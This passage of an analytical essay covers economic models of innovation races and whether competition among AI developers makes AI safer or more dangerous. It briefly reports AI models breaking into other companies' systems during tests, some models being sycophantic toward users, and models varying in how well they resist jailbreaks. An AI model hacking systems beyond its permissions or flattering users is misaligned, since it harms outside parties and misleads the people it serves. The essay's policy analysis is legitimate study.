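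The fitted curve peaks at about 0.95, close to the median, so many industries lay on each side of the peak. On this curve, an industry at 0.90 would have about 36% fewer citation-weighted patents than it would at the peak, and an industry at 1 would have about 44% fewer.

The correlation might arise because innovation changes competition, for example if a successful inventor drives out its rivals. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at changes in competition caused by government policy: the privatizations of the Thatcher years, the European single market, and interventions by Britain's competition authority. They found almost the same curve. The model also predicted that technology gaps between firms would be wider in more competitive industries, and that the inverted-U would be steeper where firms were closer together in technology. The data fit both predictions.

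The theory fits the shape of the British curve better than its size. In every case where the model's formulas give an inverted U, innovation rises by at most about 10% on the way to the peak and falls by at most about 6% after it. Citation-weighted patents are not the same as the model's innovations, and a version of the model with larger technology gaps might fit the data better. Still, something besides the model's two forces may explain much of the difference between British industries.

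### Later tests

The Nobel prize brought the 2005 article new readers, including the statistician Andrew Gelman. In *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025), he objected that the data points look more like a curve that rises and then flattens than an inverted U. Fitting a quadratic to such data can produce a fall that isn't there, because a quadratic can't level off.

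In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), Gelman then reanalyzed the data using a curve that can bend at any point and doesn't have to fall afterwards. He still found an inverted-U. He put the probability that innovation first rises and then falls at over 99%, but this assumes that the curve has the same shape in every industry, and some of the 17 industries have too little data to estimate their curves separately. He did not address whether patents are a good measure of innovation or profit margins a good measure of competition. When Aghion and colleagues used research spending in place of patents, they again found an inverted-U, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

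Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied listed manufacturing companies in the United States, also using citation-weighted patents, and found that innovation falls slightly as competition increases. To separate the effect of competition from its causes, he used exchange rates, which make foreign rivals' products cheaper or more expensive for reasons unrelated to an industry's inventions. The result held under many alternative assumptions. It differs from the British finding but doesn't necessarily contradict it. In Aghion and colleagues' model, innovation peaks at a lower level of competition when firms are further apart technologically, so a country with wide technology gaps could be past the peak in most of its industries. But because the model allows innovation to rise, fall or do both as competition increases, it is not much help in predicting what will happen in a particular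 industry until somebody measures the gaps.

The closest studied parallel to AI is the market for personal computer processors, which Intel and its smaller rival AMD dominated. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011), Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon estimated how customers and both companies behave, then simulated the market without AMD. In the simulation, Intel's chips improved 4.2% faster, but higher prices cost customers $12 billion a year.

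The reason is that chips last, so someone who already owns an Intel processor will buy another only if the new one is noticeably better. Even a monopolist therefore has to compete with the chips it has already sold. Without AMD, Intel could also charge more for each improvement. AI developers mostly charge for subscriptions or use, so they don't have to persuade customers to replace something they own. A monopolist in AI would therefore lack one of the pressures that would have kept Intel innovating. The 4.2% figure also comes from a simulation, since nobody has observed this market without AMD.

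Gilbert reviewed many earlier studies and found little evidence that monopoly encourages new products and some evidence that competition does. He also found modest support for the view that new production methods are worth more to large firms, which can apply the savings to more output. An AI model sold to customers is a new product, but a developer that also uses the model to speed up its own research has improved its production method too. Evidence from other industries gives some reason to expect rivalry to speed up AI development, but no reliable estimate of how much.

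### A prize without danger

In these models, the worst outcome for a firm is losing the race and the money it spent. Winning benefits the winner, and harm to anyone outside the race, such as damage from a poisoned river, does not affect how fast the firms go.

Danger to the firms themselves may not slow them much either. Suppose the invention in Lee and Wilde's race does damage of 1 to each firm, whichever makes it. The total damage then equals the prize of 2, so the firms can't gain jointly even if the research is free. They would do best if both stayed out and got 0 each. But if they race, the danger lowers each firm's hazard rate only from 1.36 to 1.32, and each expects to lose 0.32. A firm that dropped out would save its research costs but lose about 0.93, because its rival would soon cause the damage anyway.

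The patent-race models from Loury onward left out such shared dangers. Four decades after his work on preemption, Fudenberg returned to technology races with Koh in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which adds a risk of disaster that grows as the leading firm's technology advances. In other economists' models, each developer chooses how much safety to give up for speed.

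## The case that competition makes AI more dangerous

The case that competition makes AI more dangerous rests on the claims that safety effort slows a developer down, that developers benefit from being first, and that most of the harm from carelessness falls on other people. On this view, when one developer cuts its safety effort to move faster, its rivals stand to lose more by staying careful, so they have a reason to cut theirs too.

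Competition can make AI more dangerous even if no developer is reckless or unaware of the danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), treats racing as an amplifier of other risks because developers under pressure release models before testing them properly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that building artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at every kind of intellectual work) without regard for safety is "faster and easier" than building a safe version.

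### Why firms underinvest in safety

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, set out the economics behind the first three steps. Being careful takes staff and money. It can also make a product worse, as when a self-driving car has to stay below a certain speed. Sometimes it rules a product out, as when a company declines to build a face recognition system that would threaten civil liberties.

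In most industries, companies get much of this money back. Customers pay more for safe products, and careless companies face lawsuits and fines. Askell and colleagues argue that AI developers have the same incentives, but weaker ones. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is before they buy it, and they can't safely wait to see what goes wrong if the failure might be irreversible. Developers can't measure the danger well either, so an overconfident one will do too little even by its own standards. A company also can't pay out more than it has. If a developer could pay at most $100 billion, a disaster that did $2 trillion of damage would cost it no more than one that did $200 billion.

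Competition adds to these reasons because developers lose more by delaying when they have rivals. Drug companies also race to market, but they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers have together raised the minimum level of safety to one most people accept. On this account, competition pushes safety down to whatever minimum outsiders have set, and in 2019 Askell and colleagues thought outsiders had set a very low one for AI.

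### A leader with a rival close behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models the fourth step as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails to do so, the resulting disaster ruins every team.

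A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e*, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the best team leads the second by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*, and would then get about *s* − *D*. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as

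*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or full safety if *D*/*e* is above 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team could overtake it by choosing a safety level just under 0.4. The second team's expected payoff would then be just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it stayed behind. Doubling the lead would allow a safety level of 0.8 and cut the chance of disaster to 20%.

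The same team would win if every team took full precautions. The leader would then get 1 and the second team 0.5, compared with 0.4 and 0.2 in the race. The race therefore only increases the risk, which leaves both teams worse off. The model also leaves out harm to outsiders. Its teams run a 60% risk of a disaster that would ruin them too, and they would have even less reason to be careful if part of the damage fell on other people instead.

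Reducing enmity helps as much as lengthening the lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by every firm to give away part of any enormous profit. Suppose each firm pledges half, and values money that anyone gives away 60% as much as money it keeps. Effective enmity then falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, because the gap between winning and losing is smaller, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64. The pledge works only if the firms believe it, and a firm that won the race might be powerful enough to break it.

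### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random value between 0 and some maximum. When the maximum is low, a team's success depends much more on cutting corners than on skill. The table applies their formulas with maximum capability and enmity both set to 0.5.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
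|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

In every row of the table, adding teams makes the race more dangerous. When teams know everyone's capability, this happens because the gap between the best two narrows as more teams join. When they know no one's capability, it happens because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With five teams, it has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favor encouraging teams to merge, though a merger also changes a market in ways their model leaves out.

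The exception is when skill counts for much more, with a maximum capability of 5, and each team knows only its own skill level. Going from two teams to five then cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

More surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know nothing at all. With a maximum capability of 2, two ignorant teams would take full precautions. If they knew each other's capabilities, the leader would do so only when ahead by at least 0.5. The average lead is 0.67, but some races would be close, and in those the leader would cut its safety. Longer leads in other races can't offset this, because a team can't be more than fully safe, so the average risk is 23%.

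Rivals can learn what a developer is able to build even from its safety warnings. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, starts from Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement helped people defend their systems, but competitors also learned from it what Anthropic could build. In Ding's model, the laboratory with the most valuable lead loses most if a rival speeds up, so it withholds warnings more often. Public records don't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans, but OpenAI has reported that it began work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

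Ding concludes that a laboratory's warnings lower the overall risk, even if they speed up a rival, when its only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory would stay silent if warning raised the risk. Outside rewards for reporting can undo this result, because a laboratory may then issue a warning that does more to speed up its rival than to protect anyone.

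### The prize and the shared danger

A developer in a race has two reasons to go too fast. It wants the prize, and it counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds for all the competitors. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much each reason contributes. In the model, three developers choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable, during a period when AI increasingly automates AI research. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a rule instead holds all three to the same share, set at the level that is best for them jointly, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

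Removing the contest for the prize, while each developer still ignores the danger to the others, closes over 90% of that gap. The contest's share of the gap depends on whether Gan removes it before or after removing the developers' disregard for that danger. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgments, not measurements. The finding that the prize for winning drives much of the race is more useful than the absolute figures. It suggests that making developers pay for the danger they impose on one another would not be enough to stop the race. Requiring safety work alone would not be enough either. If every developer in the model had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety but could still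 race, the chance of catastrophe would be about 54%.

### A race in many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers choose between SAFE and UNSAFE in every round, whereas Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once. Playing SAFE costs money, while UNSAFE is free and makes a developer faster by a factor *s*. A developer that plays UNSAFE throughout has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. If outsiders catch a developer playing UNSAFE, it earns nothing in that round. Developers sell products along the way, and whoever finishes first gets a large prize. They tend to copy developers that are doing better rather than calculate the best strategy.

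When the race is nearly over, the prize matters far more than sales or the cost of safety precautions. If unsafe developers are *s* times as fast as safe ones, two unsafe developers finish sooner and earn *s* times as much per round as two safe ones, provided nothing goes wrong. If the chance of a setback is *p*, they earn (1 − *p*)*s* times as much on average. Both developers are therefore better off being safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. For example, if unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the chance of a setback must be above 33%.

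But a safe developer with an unsafe rival gets none of the prize, so safety spreads by imitation only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 78% in the example. When *p* is between 33% and 78%, both developers end up unsafe even though mutual safety would be better for both. At 60%, each gets 40% less than it would if both were safe.

Some developers in the model play SAFE at first and then copy their rival's last move. This strategy sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but it makes little difference here because the prize is much larger than anything a developer can gain or lose in the rounds before it. With more than two developers, they wrongly choose to be unsafe over a wider range of conditions, since one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize.

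Han and colleagues conclude that unsafe speed is socially desirable when the chance of a setback is below 33%. At 10%, two unsafe developers earn 35% more per round than two safe ones, and a regulator who forced them to be careful would make them worse off. When the finish is far off, developers can even be too careful. Suppose the market is worth 4 per round, care costs 1, and outsiders catch an unsafe developer 60% of the time. By the model's formulas, two unsafe developers would earn more than two safe ones if the chance of a setback is below 22%. But imitation still leads them to play SAFE, because an unsafe developer that gets caught loses the whole market to a careful rival.

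Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out effects on everyone else. That is reasonable if the setback is a failed product. If the setback is a disaster that also harms outsiders by as much as the whole prize is worth, the first threshold falls from 33% to 17%. Benefits to outsiders from faster AI would raise the threshold again, but never above 33%.

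The result also depends on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) modelled the same race on networks where a few developers have many rivals and most have only a few, and found much less unsafe play than when every developer competes with every other. This finding is less reassuring about the companies at the frontier, because nearly all of them compete directly with one another.

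### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues don't think a race to the bottom is inevitable. They identify five things that make it easier for developers to be careful together. One is trust, meaning a developer's confidence that its rivals will be careful. The others are the four payoffs in a game between two developers. In the stag hunt described earlier, a developer does better by being careful only if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will be careful too. The table shows how that threshold changes when one payoff changes by half a point.

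| Change to the stag hunt | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Both being careful pays 3.5 instead of 3 | 40% |
| Rushing past a careful rival pays 1.5 instead of 2 | 40% |
| Being careful while a rival rushes pays 0.5 instead of 0 | 33% |
| Both rushing pays 0.5 instead of 1 | 33% |

Developers have more reason to be careful when rushing can lead to fines and lawsuits and when customers pay more for safe products. Close competition makes cooperation harder, because a developer just behind the leader gains more by abandoning it.

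Trust also builds more trust, so Askell and colleagues want developers to be open about what they are doing. Armstrong finds that information makes races more dangerous, but the teams in his model learn how capable their rivals are, whereas trust depends on knowing how careful they are. A developer could in principle show its rivals that it is careful without revealing how capable it is. Ding's warnings show why this is difficult in practice, since evidence that a system has a dangerous capability also reveals what the system can do.

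### Whether safety costs speed

All these models assume that safety slows developers down, so they are not evidence that it does. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score, Han and colleagues give unsafe developers extra speed, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models rival countries, assumes that safety reduces capability.

Askell and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that money spent on safety adds less to speed than the same money would add elsewhere. Even that is doubtful for safety work that also improves the product, such as getting a model to follow instructions more reliably. The argument applies to other safety measures, such as long tests before a release, research on dangers that customers never notice, and decisions not to build something.

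Speed might also help safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this argument in *Against racing to AGI*, although they oppose racing. Researchers may learn more about controlling powerful AI from powerful models than from weak ones, and powerful models can do some of the research themselves. If so, slowing AI development also slows the work that would make AI safe.

In Gan's model, whether delay helps depends on whether safety knowledge builds up with time. If it does, a month's delay means that developers understand every later model better. If it doesn't, and the danger comes from having powerful models in use at all, delay prolongs the exposure and makes things worse. Gan's main calculation assumes that a given share of computing power produces the same amount of safety knowledge every month, however capable the models are. This leaves out an effect that defenders of speed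 rely on, that safety research is more productive with more capable models, and the omission explains much of the benefit the calculation finds in slowing down.

### Whether anyone can win

Askell and colleagues concede that being first may not be an advantage overall. A company that enters a market later can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes, and some scholars think this benefit usually outweighs the benefits of being first.

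*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that AI competition has no finish line and that a lead is worth much less than people suppose, mainly because knowledge leaks. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said little about its methods. But competitors could see that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Customers also switch easily between models, so a leader has trouble keeping them.

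Leaks make winning less valuable, which in Armstrong's formula lowers enmity and so increases safety. But leaks also shorten the lead. If they halve the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.25, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. So evidence that rivals catch up within months doesn't show that a race is harmless. Askell and colleagues point out that an endless race can also keep up the pressure if developers are close together and still gain from being ahead.

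Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a lead could still last if AI sped up its own development enough. They doubt this will happen, because research usually brings diminishing returns and the supply of chips and electricity would limit the pace. Others find a lasting winner more plausible, at least among countries. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute for international affairs oiip, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. The safety argument depends more on what developers believe than on who is right, because a developer that expects the winner to take everything will cut corners to win, even if the prize turns out to be small.

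### Talk of a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. They warned that such language could itself encourage corner-cutting or conflict, and looked for descriptions that would encourage collaboration. Because of this concern, Bova and colleagues, who build on Armstrong's model of a race, mostly write "competition" instead of "race".

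Most of the later criticism concerns the supposed race between the United States and China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies and investors have used the idea of this race to argue against regulation. In 2024, for instance, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". But the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, is mostly about getting existing industries to use AI and doesn't mention AGI.

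Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can create one, because each country sees the other's investment as aggressive. At least anecdotal evidence supports this. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025 said that the American government's AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safeguards.

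Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think advocates of a national race have the wrong game in mind. The advocates see a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing endangers the winner too, and that the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. They accept that it may make sense to race against an opponent who is certain to race, but not otherwise, which makes the game more like a stag hunt. (Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that rival firms may hold back if further advances add enough risk.)

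These criticisms are a good reason to doubt that two governments are already racing to AGI. They are much weaker against the claim that companies are racing, since the leading developers compete for customers, chips and investors whether or not anyone calls it a race. But talk of a race can still affect how they compete if they are in a stag hunt, where each developer prefers to be careful as long as its rivals are. A developer that would otherwise have been careful may then rush because it keeps hearing that its rivals will.

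## The case that competition makes AI safer

People who think competition makes AI safer argue that safety can help a developer as well as slow it down, because customers reward safe products. They say companies also copy one another's good practices to attract staff and customers. They also expect several companies trying different methods to find good ones sooner than one company would.

### Market discipline

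Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, considers two developers with equally capable models, one of them demonstrably safer. Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, expects most buyers to choose the safer model. Large companies have the most to lose from an AI accident, so their directors and insurers would look into a model's risks before the company signed a contract. Frazier suggests that some business leaders may already be slower to adopt SpaceXAI's Grok than certain versions of ChatGPT for this reason, but gives no sales figures.

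Competition for buyers can make AI safer only if buyers know the risks and have enough different models to choose from. Frazier thinks buyers are becoming better informed, partly because researchers publish tests of models and a California law, SB 53, makes developers disclose some safety information. But choice was still limited in January 2026, when OpenAI had about 60% of the consumer market by Frazier's figures.

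A company without competitors can neglect its customers. Frazier's example is Western Union, which bought its early rivals and came to dominate the American telegraph. In the 1880s, a ten-word telegram cost 38 cents in the United States, while a twenty-word telegram cost 25 cents in England, about a third as much per word. But the British Post Office had held a monopoly on inland telegrams since 1870, so the low English price is poor evidence that competition benefits customers.

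Courts can also punish a company for harming its users. In August 2025, OpenAI faced its first wrongful-death lawsuit, over the suicide of a teenager who had discussed his plans with ChatGPT for months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

### Rivals as testers

A developer has the skill to find flaws in a competitor's model and a commercial reason to publish them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic did this cooperatively. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both relaxed some safeguards to allow the tests. They published the results in August.

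OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 stuck to a system's built-in instructions better than any of its own models when a user pressed for something else. The Claude models were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time on questions that tempt a model to make up facts, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made up more.

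Engadget reports that in Anthropic's tests, o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 raised concerns about misuse. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, telling users what they wanted to hear.

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, each company published some results that favored its rival. VentureBeat reported that the companies expected such tests to help business customers choose between models. But OpenAI warned against reading the results as a ranking, because each company knew its own models better. OpenAI had also developed the tests of conflicting instructions by attacking its own models, which may have made Claude look better. The weaknesses Anthropic found mostly matched problems OpenAI was already working on. The exercise is good evidence that rivals can check each other's models, but weaker evidence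 that such checks change what developers do.

Testing of this kind also needs the rival's permission. After the tests but before the results came out, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI was using it to improve competing products. Dataconomy (2025) reports that OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba called the cutoff unrelated to the tests, and that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the companies later came close to an agreement to stress-test each other's AI, but that it collapsed after reaching the contracts stage. A developer can still buy access to a rival's model and look for flaws on its own, but the rival can close the account, and customers may be skeptical of flaws reported by a competitor.

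### How often failures become public

An example with invented numbers shows when market discipline works. Suppose a developer's model will fail in some serious way unless the developer spends 10 on precautions, and that the developer loses 20 in sales if the failure becomes public. If 60% of such failures become public, skipping the precautions costs 12 on average, so taking them is more profitable. If only 30% do, skipping them costs 6, and a developer interested only in profit will skip them. The threshold is 50%, which is the cost of the precautions divided by the sales at stake.

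Competition changes both the cost of an exposed failure and the cost of care. A monopolist's customers have nowhere else to go, so an exposed failure might cost it 5 instead of 20. Since care costs 10, it wouldn't pay even if every failure became public. But a developer with rivals also loses customers while it tests. If this raises the cost of care from 10 to 15, care pays only when more than 75% of failures become public.

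The next table keeps the cost of care at 10 and adds failures that harm outsiders. The assumption is that customers react less strongly to these, so an exposed one costs only 5 in sales.

| Who suffers the failure | Developer's loss if it becomes public | Share that become public | Average cost of carelessness | Does care pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 20 | 60% | 12 | Yes |
| Customers | 20 | 30% | 6 | No |
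| Outsiders | 5 | 100% | 5 | No |
| Outsiders who can sue for 15 | 20 | 60% | 12 | Yes |

For harm to customers, visibility determines whether competition rewards care. Harm to third parties is a harder case, because somebody must also be able to make the developer pay. Rare disasters are harder still. If carelessness led to a failure only 1% of the time, the developer would need to risk losing more than 1,000 for care to be worthwhile, even with perfect visibility, and it may not have that much to lose.

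Harm to outsiders can also stay hidden for longer. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other companies' systems during tests that had mistakenly given them internet access. The earliest case dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the affected companies had known about it, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Customers could not have held it against Anthropic during those months. Days later, OpenAI announced that Irregular, an outside testing firm, had found a similar case involving OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

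Outside testers can therefore find failures that customers would miss, but they depend on the developers for access. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that both companies are expanding their work with such testers amid doubts about the testers' methods and independence. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. In October, Antonelli (2026) reported in *OpenAI e Anthropic querem controlar relatórios de segurança da IA* that the two companies were discussing control over the testers' safety reports. More testers won't help much if they lack the time to find failures or can't publish them.

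### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can improve the whole industry by example. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and the public can oversee AI better if the company shares detailed analyses of the risks. Developers need to attract talented staff as well as customers, and good practices attract such staff, which gives competitors a reason to match those practices.

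Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes how competition for recruits can spread responsible practices. Many recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. He has sometimes seen similar effects with customers and the media. He is not arguing that a careful company should rush to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, and he accepts that commercial competition also drives a "very real" race to the bottom.

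The process resembles Schumpeter's account of the power loom. The first company to adopt a practice gains an advantage in hiring, which disappears once rivals copy the practice, but everyone else still benefits. Competition for employees could also reduce harms that customers ignore, because employees can see inside the company and many of them worry about its effects on outsiders. More than 1,300 employees of leading developers signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026).

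Some people do choose employers this way. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) says he moved because it might be the best way for him to help the arrival of advanced AI go well, though he doubts that Anthropic is the best place to do this. CTech reports that Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, but resigned in September 2026 after concluding that no company could currently be trusted to build AI that outperforms people at a broad range of tasks.

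Competition for researchers is more likely to spread cheap safety practices than expensive ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a practice costs $20 million a year, and that a company without it loses ten researchers, each worth $3 million a year more to the company than their pay. Copying the practice saves the company $10 million a year. A long delay before each release, costing $500 million a year in sales, would be worth copying only if the company would otherwise lose more than 160 such researchers.

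Amodei's evidence is his own experience. He doesn't name the practices involved in these cases or say how many companies adopted them after showing interest. He does discuss one practice in detail, which is giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and a White House accord later advocated similar steps across the industry. This is some evidence that the practice spread, but with help from government.

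In the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Adam Gleave argued that we are only as safe as the least safe model, so safety researchers need to produce techniques so effective that they become competitive advantages. Even companies that don't care about safety might adopt a technique that makes their products better.

Amodei admits to a tension in his strategy. The race to the top works best for the leading company, which can pull others upward "with more force", but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Nobody has measured either effect, but suppose each generation of models carries a 2% risk of a serious accident, and the leader's example cuts this to 1.5%. If the extra speed leaves everyone less time to prepare and raises the risk by a fifth, the result is 1.8%, and the lead has still helped. If it raises the risk by half, the result is 2.25%, and the world would have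 been safer without the careful leader.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to an essay Amodei published in September. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

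The race to the top is supposed to work through self-interest, so self-interest alone doesn't refute it. A practice that helps Anthropic hire people can still make AI safer if its rivals copy it. Karpf's doubts about outside evaluators are more damaging, because market discipline also depends on those evaluators. He notes that banks have supervisors in their offices because governments require it. An evaluator who works at Anthropic for a fifth of what its employees earn will eventually apply for a job there, and one whose pay matches theirs would depend on the same funders. Amodei's November essay partly answers this objection by proposing that the law require such evaluators.

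### Several approaches at once

Frazier's other argument for competition is that nobody yet knows the best way to build safe AI, so it is better for many companies to try. When Ford, General Motors and Chrysler dominated the American car market, Frazier writes, their cars looked alike and innovation followed similar paths. (Schumpeter, by contrast, thought the three dominant companies kept improving their cars.)

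Frazier thinks regulation can have the same effect as a monopoly. If courts and regulators treat new risks as worse than familiar ones, developers will stick to established methods even when untested ones might be safer. In the drug industry, the cost and uncertainty of approval keep small companies out, and large ones can keep making money from old drugs. Askell and colleagues used the same industry to show that outside rules stop competition from lowering safety. Both may be right, since strict trials can keep bad drugs off the market but also delay good ones. Frazier accepts that looser rules might harm more patients.

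The chance of finding a way to control powerful AI is higher when several companies try different approaches. If each approach has a 30% chance of working and the attempts are independent, three companies have a 66% chance of finding at least one that works. In practice the gain is smaller, because the leading developers train similar models and hire from one another, so their approaches are likely to fail together. The other companies must also learn of the successful method and use it.

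The same calculation applies to accidents. If each company has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of three will is about 14%. Frazier concedes that many developers at the frontier may make the worst outcomes more likely, including loss of control and the theft of a model's weights. Frazier accepts this risk, arguing that the alternative is certain to bring stagnation and industry influence over regulators, and that a market with many companies can adapt and correct itself.

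That is a good argument about expensive telegrams or slow drug development, where people can recognize a mistake and fix it later. It is much weaker for an accident that can't be corrected. Some of Frazier's own proposals, such as public computing centers and joint research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), would add variety without relying on rivalry alone.

### The careful leader

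If one developer is more careful than the others, there is a case for keeping it ahead, both to set an example and to stop a careless company from developing powerful AI first. But more than one company can believe it is the careful one. Coxon described the reasoning inside Anthropic: "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that this belief feeds the race. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing the letter. He says people who think their company will do more good than its competitors find it easier to compromise on safety to stay ahead. He writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later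 came to see pushing toward AI that improves itself as desirable. He also points out that the company dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

The belief also gives a company a reason to keep distrusting its rivals. If Anthropic came to trust OpenAI more, Zarkesh argues, it would find its own speed harder to justify on safety grounds. In a stag hunt, two developers that each believe only they can be trusted will both rush, even though both would prefer that neither rushed.

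Distrust can also make enemies. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, with a lead of 0.2, raising the second team's enmity (how much it minds losing) from 0.5 to 0.8 would cut the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.25. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic's race to the top has failed because the company talked too little with its peers, and that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you want to influence. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (July 2026) described Anthropic as the most isolated of the leading AI companies. But a company could also become isolated by keeping to principles that its competitors find inconvenient.

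Zarkesh's evidence comes mainly from his time at the company and from hundreds of conversations after he left. The changes in Anthropic's strategy fit his explanation, but they would also fit a company that reasonably concluded its rivals would go ahead whatever it did. His claim that Anthropic significantly sped up the race is a judgment about what would have happened without Anthropic. He also gives the company a great deal of credit for its safety research and for recent sacrifices, such as delaying the training of its next frontier model.

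*Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter. Amodei partly answers it in his November essay, writing that the company has made many mistakes but has repeatedly given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If he is right, a careful developer loses less influence by falling slightly behind, which weakens the safety argument for staying in front.

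## The case that the effect depends on risk, timing and what rivals can see

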